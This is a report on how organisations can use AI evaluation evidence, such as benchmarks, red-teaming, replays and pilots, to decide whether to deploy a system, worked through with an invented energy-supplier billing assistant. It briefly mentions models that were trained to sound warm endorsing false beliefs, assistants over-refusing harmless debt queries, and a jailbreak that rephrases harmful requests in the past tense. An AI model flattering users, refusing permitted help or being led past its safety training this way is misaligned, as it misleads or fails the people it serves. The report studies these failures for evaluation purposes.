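# How organisations can use evaluation evidence to decide on deploying AI systems

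## What a deploying organisation must decide, and the evidence it has

An evaluation of an AI system is a systematic assessment of what the system can do, how it tends to behave, or what effects its use has. Developers, the companies that train AI models, run evaluations to improve their models and compare them with rival products. Governments run them to look for dangerous capabilities. A deploying organisation is one that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank, hospital, council or retailer. It reads evaluation results because it must decide whether to use a particular system. It usually did not train the model, and it did not design most of the tests whose results it has.

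*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies of recommended practice, found that "evaluation" can mean anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of systemic risk. A manager who receives "an evaluation" from a vendor therefore needs to know how it was done and which decision it can inform.

### The decisions

The purchase is the most visible decision, but an organisation faces several:

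- whether to buy the system at all, given what the present way of working costs and how often it fails
- which tasks to give to the system and which to keep with staff
- whether a person reviews every output before it takes effect, reviews a sample, or reviews none
- after release, whether to expand the system to more tasks and users, restrict it, or withdraw it.

These decisions need different evidence. A ranking may be enough to choose between two vendors, but to remove human review, an organisation needs to know how often the system makes mistakes that reviewers now catch. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of a transport company that wants to know which steps in routing, exception handling and customer notification can run from end to end without a person, and where dispatchers must still correct the output. The company cannot learn this from a single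 score for the whole system. Organisations also need evidence to decide whether to withdraw a system. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in its setting, lists decommissioning alongside deployment among the decisions that evaluation should inform.

Each decision also concerns a particular configuration, which is the model version together with its instructions, tools, data sources, safeguards and settings. If the system to be deployed can access customer accounts, a score for the same model without that access applies to a different configuration, even if the product name is the same.

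A hypothetical energy supplier is considering an AI assistant for customers' billing queries. It receives 40,000 of these a month, of which 32,000 (80%) are routine and 8,000 (20%) concern hardship support, which is help for customers who struggle to pay. The supplier worries most about serious errors, which are replies that misstate what a customer owes or is entitled to. It could let the assistant answer all queries, limit it to routine ones, have it draft replies for staff to check, or decide not to deploy it.

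### What each kind of evidence observes

Organisations deciding whether to deploy an AI system can draw on eight kinds of evidence. These differ in who or what supplies the inputs, whether real people respond to the outputs, and whether anyone tracks the consequences.

| Evidence | What happens | What it observes, and what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The system works through a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | Performance on those tasks, comparable across systems; nothing about users |
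| Adversarial test, or red-teaming | People or programs try to make the system fail | Ways in which it can fail; not how often they occur in ordinary use |
| Replay | A new system receives the inputs of past real interactions | Its handling of the organisation's own cases; not how customers would have reacted |
| User study | Recruited people carry out set tasks with the system | How people phrase requests and act on answers, under controlled conditions |
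| Pilot | A small group uses the system in live work, often with extra checks | Practical faults, workarounds, and the joint result of system and checks |
| Field trial | The organisation compares results with and without the system in normal operation | Effects on outcomes such as complaints or time spent, in that operation |
| Monitoring | The organisation tracks the system after release | Changes over time, and rarer faults as cases accumulate |
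| Incident report | Someone documents a harm or a near miss | How one failure came about; not the rate of failures |

NIST, the US standards institute, has applied several methods to the same systems. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three set scenarios, one of which was a meal planner. Under NIST's definitions, model testing confirms the capabilities that a developer claims, red-teaming looks for adverse outcomes and stress-tests safeguards, and field testing examines benefits and harms in regular use. NIST expects that field testing can show what content people actually encountered, and how often and for whom an interaction did good or harm. NIST (2025) concluded that it could combine expert annotations with the testers' own perceptions. The pilot shows that this combination is workable, but seven applications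 in three scenarios give little basis for predicting how any other product will behave.

A test's label is a poor guide to what the test involved. NIST's field testing takes place in "pseudo-real world conditions", which makes it close to a user study in the table above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "field testing" for tests in a real operational environment. A buyer who reads "field-tested" in a brochure should ask the vendor which kind of test it means.

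A lack of reported problems is also easy to misread. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, because teams with limited access or resources often miss faults. A lack of incident reports is similarly weak evidence, because customers may not notice a wrong answer or may not bother to complain.

Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, recommend red-teaming early, to learn how a product fails, and benchmarking later, once it is clear what to measure. Both run organisations that carry out evaluations, so they have a stake in the subject, but the advice is sensible. Buyers often get the evidence in the reverse order, because they see benchmark scores in the sales material before they have worked out which failures would harm them. Monitoring after deployment covers the system in actual use, but its methods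 remain unsettled. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on how to do it.

### Construct, predictive and external validity

A test result can inform a decision only through a claim about what the result means, such as "this score means that the assistant gives customers correct advice". The study of measurement has terms for describing how such claims go wrong. One is "construct", which means the property that a test is meant to measure. Examples include correctness of advice and over-reliance, the habit of trusting a system's answers more than they deserve.

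Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. A written quiz on road signs has poor construct validity as a measure of driving skill because it tests knowledge of road signs, however carefully a driving school marks it. A test that awards points for polite, fluent replies would also have poor construct validity if the supplier reported the total as "quality of advice".

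Predictive validity is the degree to which test results forecast results in later use. A mock exam has it if the pupils who do well in it also do well in the real exam. Establishing this requires comparing the two sets of marks, not just reading the mock paper. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats predictive validity in AI as whether a score forecasts performance in deployment, and argues that benchmark success and deployment value remain disconnected.

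External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, places, times and configurations. A motorist who accurately measures a car's fuel consumption on flat roads in mild weather may still learn little about how much fuel it will use in the mountains in winter.

Success on one of these does not imply success on the others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Such a trial can show that access to AI caused a difference among its participants, but this alone does not show that the difference will recur in another organisation or with another version of the system. A valid measure of the construct also does not establish what caused a change in it.

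Checking a forecast requires a trusted measure of the outcome, which some fields lack. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out criterion validity, which includes predictive validity, because the constructs it examines have no established gold-standard measure. A billing department, by contrast, can check a customer's account to establish what they owed, though it may need an experienced adviser to settle a hardship entitlement.

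### Abstract, contextual and systematic evidence

Schwartz and Waters sort evidence by the kind of knowledge it produces. Benchmarks and similar tests produce abstract knowledge of what a model can do in principle, such as solving the equations in a standard test set. Usability tests, audits, pilots and incident reports produce contextual knowledge of outcomes in a particular setting. Long-running field studies and monitoring at many sites produce systematic knowledge of cumulative effects across organisations and over time. This can show, for example, whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, and who takes on new risks. Schwartz and Waters compare the three kinds to laboratory results, case reports and epidemiological surveillance in medicine.

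A field study of generative AI at work found that it added work and friction. People juggled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of duties, and felt their work was more intense and more fragmented. An organisation that had only abstract capability scores might have presumed a gain in productivity. The study's contextual knowledge helps the managers of that workplace, but determining whether the pattern holds across a sector requires systematic evidence.

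On this account, most organisations have some abstract and contextual evidence but lack a structured way to turn it into a decision. Schwartz and Waters call existing results "too localized, partial, or inconsistent" to support deployment decisions. Pilots and usability tests rarely record their findings in a shared form, so nobody can compare results across sites. Scripted tests capture only prompts and responses, so they do not show whether an employee needed ten minutes to verify a correct answer or whether a customer noticed a wrong one. A headline figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact) rarely comes with an account of 11% of what, for whom, or under which circumstances. Two systems with the same figure can behave very differently for different groups of users. Combining scores from many benchmarks does not fix this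 and may compound the sampling errors in each.

The buyer must then reinterpret abstract scores for a setting the testers never saw. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes that organisations first turn their concerns into measurable targets. It adds that many adopters have no evaluators of their own. They rely on whatever tools are available, and the resulting numbers look rigorous but may offer weak guidance.

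Schwartz and Waters have a stake in the shortage they describe, because they write for FRAME, a forum that is building a testing sandbox for large trials with recruited users. Their account of what the usual methods omit is still convincing, but their complaint about localised evidence deserves more caution. A policymaker who wants to know how AI affects a whole sector can learn little from one company's pilot. The energy supplier only needs to know about its own customers and tariffs, so a careful test on its own cases may be more useful to it than an average over a hundred other firms. Local evidence is inadequate for a deploying organisation when there are too few cases or nobody recorded the conditions.

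### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in use. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a central challenge in assessing AI because systems often perform impressively in controlled settings but worse in real conditions. They attribute the gap to several causes. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Some models have trained on questions that are later used to test them, which inflates their scores. No test before release can anticipate every way in which a system will fail. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

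Some of the cases they cite bear directly on customer service. In one study, language models further trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a buyer comparing scores would have seen little sign of the problem. Another study found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly on complex tasks when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools were speeding them up. The tools in that experiment are now more than a year old, and the figure may no longer hold. The study still shows that satisfaction surveys can mislead, since those programmers would have reported that the tools saved them time.

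In a medical example, Bengio and colleagues cite clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions" with models that had scored well on benchmarks. Bhimani (2025), chief medical officer of the system's developer, Hippocratic AI, describes these as 307,038 calls that 6,234 licensed clinicians evaluated. The method drew on red-teaming, according to the study's preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. The calls therefore look more like a very large structured test than a record of ordinary patient care. They support the view that wider testing finds faults that benchmarks miss, but they provide less evidence about what happens once patients use the system.

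The size of the gap depends on the test, the users and the configuration, so these cases do not give buyers a standard amount to take off a vendor's score. Each organisation has to estimate the gap for itself.

### The supplier's three results

The energy supplier now has three pieces of evidence about its billing assistant. All the figures are invented.

The vendor tested the assistant on 2,000 questions and found 10 serious errors, 4 of them in 1,900 routine questions and 6 in 100 hardship questions. The supplier then replayed 600 of its own past queries through the assistant. Its staff confirmed 12 serious errors, 2 in 480 routine queries and 10 in 120 hardship queries. Finally, the supplier ran a pilot in which the assistant wrote 300 replies and staff checked each one before sending it, and no serious error reached a customer.

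| Evidence | Cases | Serious errors: routine | Serious errors: hardship | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor test | 2,000 questions | 4 in 1,900 | 6 in 100 | 0.5% |
| Replay | 600 past queries | 2 in 480 | 10 in 120 | 2% |
| Pilot | 300 checked replies | – | – | 0% (none reached a customer) |

Across 40,000 queries a month, the vendor test's rate of 0.5% would mean 200 customers with a wrong bill or a wrong account of their entitlements. The replay's rate of 2% would mean 800, and the 0% seen in the live pilot would mean none. All three results were counted correctly, so the sales team, the staff who ran the replay and the pilot team can each defend a different figure. The supplier's managers still have to decide which queries, if any, the assistant may answer on its own.

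## Turning an organisation's concerns into testable claims

The energy supplier's managers have three error rates for the same assistant, but nobody wrote down before the tests began what it had to get right. They are mainly worried that it will mislead customers in difficulty. No test can measure that until they define "mislead", which could mean stating a wrong balance or failing to mention help that the customer qualifies for.

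Social scientists face the same problem when they measure job satisfaction or political ideology. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps they use. Researchers systematise a loose idea by defining it precisely. They then operationalise it by building an instrument, such as a scoring guide, and apply the instrument to cases. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets people debate what to measure without knowing how the test works. For example, a hardship adviser can say what counts as misleading advice without understanding how software scores a reply.

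### Context specification, step by step

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification*, by Matthew Holmes, Thiago Lacerda and Reva Schwartz, applies this approach to deployment decisions. Context specification turns what people in a particular setting care about into named constructs before anyone chooses a test. Holmes and colleagues argue that without it, organisations credit or blame the model for effects that come from workload or incentives.

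The team first lists the people involved, including anyone the system may affect, and describes what the system is for and how else people might foreseeably use it. It also collects policies, logs, known constraints and any rules that apply.

The next step is elicitation, in which the team finds out what matters to these people through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. The team needs both the written procedures and the knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the shortcuts staff take when the queue is long. Holmes and colleagues allow a language model to summarise documents, suggest topics, or replace conversations the team cannot hold. But they add that incentives, workarounds and time pressure usually come to light only through direct contact with people.

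The team then systematises the concerns by grouping them, dropping some, and writing the rest as constructs. The wording has to be neutral and precise enough that a manager and a tester read it the same way. At the energy supplier, a complaint that "the bot fobs people off" might become "replies that deny customers support they qualify for".

Finally, the team begins to operationalise each construct by linking it to candidate indicators, which are things someone could observe or count. The evaluators settle the final metrics later.

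The result is a context brief that records who is involved, how they will use the system, which decisions are pending, what remains uncertain and what evidence would help. It also maps each concern to a construct and each construct to an indicator. For example, the supplier could map the concern "people will miss out on help" to the construct "correctness of entitlement advice", and that construct to the indicator "the share of replies in which an adviser finds a misstated entitlement".

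### How an output leads to harm

A context brief also describes linking mechanisms, which are plausible paths from what the system does, through what people do with it, to an outcome that matters. Holmes and colleagues give the example of software that ranks job applicants. Its scores may influence a recruiter, but so may the order in which it lists the applications, because a busy recruiter reads the top ones first. A test of the software alone can check the ranking but cannot show which applications the recruiter reads.

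A customer of the energy supplier who has fallen behind on her payments might ask whether she can get help, and the assistant might wrongly tell her that she does not qualify. If she believes it, she does not apply and her debt grows. She also has no reason to complain, so a count of complaints would miss this harm.

The supplier can detect the wrong reply by comparing the text with her account, but it has to look at what she did next to learn whether she gave up. Holmes and colleagues call evidence from computer tests "in silico" and evidence from the place of use "in situ". They assign computer tests to constructs about the system's own behaviour, and observation to constructs that depend on people's reactions, such as over-reliance under time pressure. Sorting the constructs this way before testing shows an organisation which questions it could never answer from a vendor's test report.

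### The rail operator's hiring tool

Holmes and colleagues work through a hypothetical case. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees is hiring controllers for safety-critical posts across 20 regions. It wants to use a vendor's tool that ranks applicants and a chatbot that lets human resources (HR) staff ask about them. The team maps the existing hiring process, reads the vendor's documents, and interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. It also asks selected HR staff to try out a mock-up of the scores and chat replies.

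The case maps four concerns to constructs, and a short sample brief lists open questions without assigning them to constructs. The last column below matches those questions to constructs where they fit.

| Concern | Construct | Open questions in the sample brief |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | None |
| Do staff lean on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often, and in which direction, do staff override the ranking? Do they read the chatbot's summary before the application? |
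| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Does anyone record the overrides? |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | None |

The brief's treatment of over-reliance is useful because it explains how the problem could arise and what behaviour would reveal it. HR staff under time pressure may accept the top-ranked candidates by default, so the operator could compare how often they override the ranking on busy and quiet days. An operator looking only at accuracy scores would have no reason to make this comparison.

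The case gives no indicators for productivity or fairness and no limits for any construct. According to the sample brief, the tool's criteria may miss the ability to manage disruption, yet none of the four constructs covers whether the tool selects people who can do the job. The brief's list of stakeholders also leaves out job applicants, although an earlier step identifies them as an affected group. Some of these gaps may be due to the sample's brevity, but an organisation that copied the sample would end up with the same gaps in its own brief.

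The four concerns also repeat, almost word for word, the generic questions that Schwartz and Waters use to illustrate systematic evidence. The case therefore shows how to assign concerns to constructs, but not that interviews at a railway would uncover concerns missing from a standard list.

### From the brief to a full evaluation

Context specification is the first stage of *CIRCLE* (Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend). Each stage produces a document for the next. The framework's example is a school system worried about teachers and pupils deferring to a chatbot.

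| Stage | What it hands on | In the school example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize: establish what matters | Context brief | Teachers and pupils may hand their own judgement to the chatbot |
| Identify: design the evaluation | Evaluation design plan | Tasks that would reveal changes in how people review content |
| Represent: run the tests | Evaluation execution plan, with transcripts and other raw results | Trials with teachers from different schools and with different experience |
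| Compare: analyse the results | Findings synthesis report | How often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes |
| Learn: explain the results to those who must act | Stakeholder insights brief | Findings that teachers can use to change their practice |
| Extend: keep watching | Continuous monitoring plan | Reliance and learning outcomes over time, which may lead to a new brief |

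This chain lets a reader trace any figure in the findings back to the concern that prompted it. *CIRCLE* is less clear about when the team must commit to its metrics. It has the team define them at the design stage, but it also lists "finalized metrics" among the products of the analysis, after the tests have run. A team that can still choose its metrics at that point may choose ones that make the system look good.

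NIST's pilot shows how much scores can depend on this choice. NIST matched its assessment questions to the construct "validity and reliability" only after testing, and says that it can do this during design in future. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, the meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Scores for an application that answered questions about television series rose across the same tests, from 2.29 to 3.55 to 4.29. A vendor could truthfully report the lowest of its three scores as its result for "validity and reliability". Buyers therefore need to decide what they will count, and in which test, before they see any results.

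### The supplier's claim

The supplier can now replace "will it mislead customers in difficulty?" with a claim that evidence could contradict: in every calendar month, the assistant, in the configuration listed for release, makes a serious error in at most 1% of the hardship queries it answers without staff review. The 1% is hypothetical, like the supplier's other figures.

| Part of the claim | What the supplier specifies | Why it matters |
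|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact configuration listed for release, recorded item by item | A change to any item calls for a fresh check |
| Population | Hardship queries that the assistant answers without staff review | Routine queries cannot dilute the error rate |
| Event | A serious error, which an adviser confirms from the account | Everyone counts the same thing |
| Period | Each calendar month | A good month cannot hide a bad one |
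| Tolerable rate | At most 1% | The supplier commits to a limit before it sees new results |

The supplier has to decide in advance how to classify some awkward cases. A customer who asks why her bill is so high may be struggling to pay without saying so, and a keyword search for "hardship" would miss her. A reply that claims to list all available support but omits a scheme misstates her entitlement, so it counts as a serious error. A reply that answers a narrow question correctly and mentions no schemes is harder to classify, and advisers should agree on a rule before they score any replies.

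The tolerable error rate depends on how much harm is acceptable, which testing cannot determine. If the assistant answered all 8,000 hardship queries a month, a 1% limit would allow up to 80 serious errors. Managers should consider both the number and the percentage, and find out how often their own advisers make the same mistakes.

The claim also changes how they interpret their existing results. For hardship queries alone, the error rate was 8.3% in the replay and 6% in the vendor's test, both well above the limit. The pilot does not test the claim, because staff checked every reply before it went out.

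*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar boundary for findings by outside assessors. Its list adds who has the authority to decide, which controls are in place, and what the assessor left out. For example, the supplier might note that it has not tested queries in languages other than English. The paper also argues that a finding should not automatically carry over to another workflow, customer base or use. Schwartz and Waters are two of the paper's four authors, so the paper extends their approach but does not independently confirm it.

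This claim covers wrong replies but not their consequences. The concern that customers will give up on applying needs a separate claim, such as that eligible customers who ask the assistant go on to apply for support at least as often as those who ask staff. The organisation can test this only by observing the assistant in use.

### Whether the process improves decisions

Nobody has yet shown that writing a context brief helps teams foresee problems. The railway and school examples are illustrations, and Holmes and colleagues themselves call for trials in real deployments, under ordinary limits of time, staff and money. Both frameworks come from FRAME, which has an interest in their adoption, and the forum's web page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, reports no evaluation results. A convincing study would give several teams the same deployment decision, have only some of them write a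 context brief, and later compare which problems each team had foreseen.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment. It tested whether a language model could do systematisation, but it assessed only the resulting definitions and not decisions made with them. The researchers had OpenAI's o3, now an old model, produce structured definitions of "hate-based rhetoric" and "digital empathy" in two ways. One used a single prompt, and the other had several AI agents review literature, simulate an expert discussion and revise drafts. The researchers also converted published definitions into the same form by hand. One expert per concept then spent about 15 hours scoring all three versions from 1 to 5.

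The AI-written versions scored at least as well as the hand-converted ones on how finely they distinguished cases and how closely they tied the concept to observable features. For clarity, all three versions of "hate-based rhetoric" scored only 1, and for "digital empathy" the single prompt scored 4 and the elaborate method 1. These scores are only a rough guide, because there was one expert per concept and both experts were co-authors. They suggest that the supplier could ask a model for candidate definitions of misleading advice, provided that hardship advisers rewrite them. The single prompt also left no record of the reasoning behind its definitions, so the advisers would have to supply their own reasons for each rule.

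Cost is another obstacle. *CIRCLE* concedes that many teams acting alone may be unable to carry out its programme of engagement, test design and trials with large and diverse groups. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October 2026, offers another way to build an evaluation from an organisation's own objectives. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, synthesise and interrogate. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the framework's flexibility but warns from experience that organisations can become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Organisations could likewise complete a context brief without showing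 that it covers the right risk.

In a small organisation, two hardship advisers, a complaints handler and someone from a debt charity could start by reading 50 past queries together and drafting a testable claim in an afternoon. They would miss some concerns, but their claim would probably still lead to a better test than one based on whatever the vendor measured.

### Who takes part, and what happens when they disagree

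Holmes and colleagues want the process to draw on people who shape the decision, people who will use or answer for the findings, and people whom the choice of criteria could help or harm. They do not say who selects these people or who settles disagreements among them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing system, and notes how hard it is to move from the needs of individuals to those of large groups. The supplier cannot interview every customer who struggles to pay, and those who agree to an interview may differ from those who have stopped opening its letters.

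Whoever organises the process of collecting concerns also influences which concerns come up. Johnson and colleagues held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of two Indian states to write scoring guides for AI images of objects such as guide canes and sarees. The participants said what a good image should show, but the researchers had already chosen the communities and the objects. Similarly, a supplier that asks customers only about wrong answers may never learn that their main difficulty is reaching a person. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counted 26 organisations whose guidance encourages giving affected people more say in decisions, but found a gap between such guidance and current practice.

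Research gives good reason to expect disagreement about what counts as fair. According to *I think this is fair* (2025), people without AI training often define fairness differently from experts, and few studies have let them set the acceptable limits. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes a prototype that people without AI training used to build their own fairness criteria by selecting, combining or inventing measures. A tool like this shows how people's criteria differ, but someone still has to choose between them.

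Suppose the supplier's collections manager would accept serious errors in 2% of hardship replies, while the debt charity's adviser wants a limit of 0.5% and would also count replies that are correct but fail to mention a relevant scheme. They do not have to resolve this yet, because the 8.3% error rate in the replay exceeds both limits and the adviser's wider definition could only raise it. If a later version of the assistant had a rate of 1.5%, it would meet the manager's limit but not the adviser's, and a named executive would have to choose between the limits and record the adviser's objection.

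## What benchmark scores predict about use

In the vendor's test, the billing assistant had an overall error rate of 0.5%, which is below the energy supplier's limit of 1% for hardship queries. (The figures in this example are invented.) Concluding from that score that the assistant will meet the limit in use requires several assumptions, most of which the supplier can check.

### From a score to a claim

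Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this reasoning as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with the assumptions A, imply the inference I. They split a broad inference into smaller steps, each with its own conditions, so that people can look for the weakest step.

The smallest step is generalisation, from the questions in the test to other questions from the same source. The tester calculates the average error:

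R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ is one of the n questions, yᵢ is its correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong reply. If the penalty is 1 for a serious error and 0 for anything else, the vendor's result is 10/2,000 = 0.005. This is a sound estimate of the rate of serious errors on new questions if the system is independent of the test questions, the questions are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

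The supplier's claim needs further steps, which the table below applies to the billing assistant.

| Step | What the supplier would have to assume | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: to more questions like the vendor's | The vendor did not build the assistant around the test questions | The vendor adjusted the assistant until it passed this set |
| Extrapolation: to the supplier's own queries | Errors are about as common there | Hardship queries make up 5% of the vendor's questions but 20% of the supplier's |
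| Conceptualisation: to "gives correct advice" | The scoring rule catches every misstated balance or entitlement | The rule passes a reply that claims to list all support but omits a scheme |
| Decision: to letting the assistant answer alone | The limit reflects the harm that errors do to each group of customers | A good average hides a high error rate among customers in difficulty |

Freiesleben and Zezulka write about models, so a deploying organisation needs one more assumption, that the vendor tested the configuration it is selling.

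The inference fails if any one of its steps fails, and the supplier can find a failed step in the vendor's own breakdown. The assistant's error rate on hardship questions was 6%, so the headline rate of 0.5% cannot support a claim about those questions, even if customers write exactly as the vendor's testers do. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports, which here would be a claim about routine questions like the vendor's.

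### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Many benchmark developers offer no evidence that their tests measure the "reasoning" or "bias" named in the heading, but buyers often assume that they do. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined benchmark scores for evidence of what the benchmarks measure. Two benchmarks of reasoning should rank models in a similar order (convergence) and agree less with a benchmark of something else (discrimination), just as two thermometers in the same room should agree more closely with each other than with a barometer.

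The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. They compared the model rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They set aside four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings, which left 48.

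Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between their scores were close to zero or negative. If two vendors each reported a good "bias" score from different benchmarks, a buyer would have little basis for comparing them.

Capability benchmarks, except for summarisation, had the opposite problem. Rankings agreed about as well between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within each group, so a buyer who sees high scores on both may be counting the same strength twice.

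BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows that a test can measure something other than what its label suggests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases. A supplier that wants to know whether an assistant treats some customers worse than others would learn little from this score.

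A shared score format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks on which a language model graded free-text answers formed a fairly distinct group, whatever they were meant to measure. Scores on two such benchmarks may therefore agree partly because of the grading method.

Some benchmarks worked as their designers intended. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for declining harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. A supplier should ask for both scores, because an overcautious assistant might decline to discuss debt with a customer who needs help.

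"Bias" may cover several distinct properties, and a model can have one without the others, so weak agreement does not prove that a safety benchmark is bad. High agreement among capability benchmarks is also ambiguous, because a model that is better at everything will rank high on all of them, and the researchers did not remove that effect. The main patterns held for models released before and after October 2024, so they do not depend on one generation of models. However, all the tests were single-turn, and billing conversations often run to several messages.

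### Benchmarks of paid work

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. These "economic" benchmarks look more relevant to a business than a physics test. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard to examine whether they measure an ability that general benchmarks miss. The snapshot covered twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 entries, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. The main analyses used the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance and reports where they failed.

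The structural test used factor analysis, which looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the economic benchmarks did not form a group of their own, which they should have done if they measured a separate ability. When Zhu extracted three factors, a single general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor.

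Zhu hid each of twelve economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The summary gave a lower squared prediction error than the average did, by 0.037 on a standardised scale (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the benchmarks contain some information that a single average loses.

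The two answers are compatible because, with only 96 entries, a second factor has to be strong to stand out from chance, while a prediction test can detect a small improvement. The predictive result is also less robust, since it held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for decision-tree methods. The summary also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, so its advantage does not show that economic benchmarks contain anything special.

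The effect of release date is probably the most useful finding for a buyer. A leaderboard that compares this month's model with one from last year largely shows that newer models are better. To choose between current products, an organisation should compare models released at about the same time. Neither of Zhu's tests measures performance at work, because both predict or explain scores on the same leaderboard.

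### Whether rankings carry over to new tasks

A ranking can be useful even when the scores behind it are too high. Researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following its original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but stayed in the same order. A result like this would help the supplier choose between two assistants, but not decide whether either meets the 1% limit, because that limit is an absolute rate and the better assistant could still be too unreliable to use.

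Rankings carry over from one evaluation to another less reliably for AI agents, systems that use software tools to complete tasks in several steps. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a contest in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again on a hidden evaluation. For planning tasks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams. For execution tasks, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

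The execution figure is weak evidence in either direction. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true relationship could be clearly negative or moderately positive. The planning result is firmer and shows that a public ranking can contain real information. But average planning scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden evaluation, and the 20 teams had only 8 different public scores, so the public ranking cannot support fine distinctions between teams.

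Patel and colleagues conclude that leaderboards should rank systems by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between a system's rank on the tasks used for scoring and its rank on new ones. This is narrower than predicting how systems will perform in later use, because the new tasks are still test tasks. They propose three tests of whether a ranking transfers, and a deploying organisation could adapt all three.

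| Test | In industrial maintenance | For the billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | Rank agents on some scenarios, then on others of the same mix | Rank assistants on half of the test queries, then on the other half |
| Transfer between subsets | Rank agents on chillers, then on hydraulic pumps | Rank assistants on routine queries, then on hardship queries |
| Changed wording or details | Rephrase a request, rename equipment, shift dates or add irrelevant facts | Rewrite queries as a worried customer might, with details out of order |

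The held-out test is the easiest to pass, so passing it is weak evidence, but failing it is a serious concern. Success rates can vary widely with the subject and wording of requests. In one set of industrial tests that Patel and colleagues cite, the success rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors. It also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vague phrasing of equipment operators, and customers asking about a bill are probably at least as vague.

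The same paper proposes a score for each system c:

PV(c) = αȲ − βσ − γIQR

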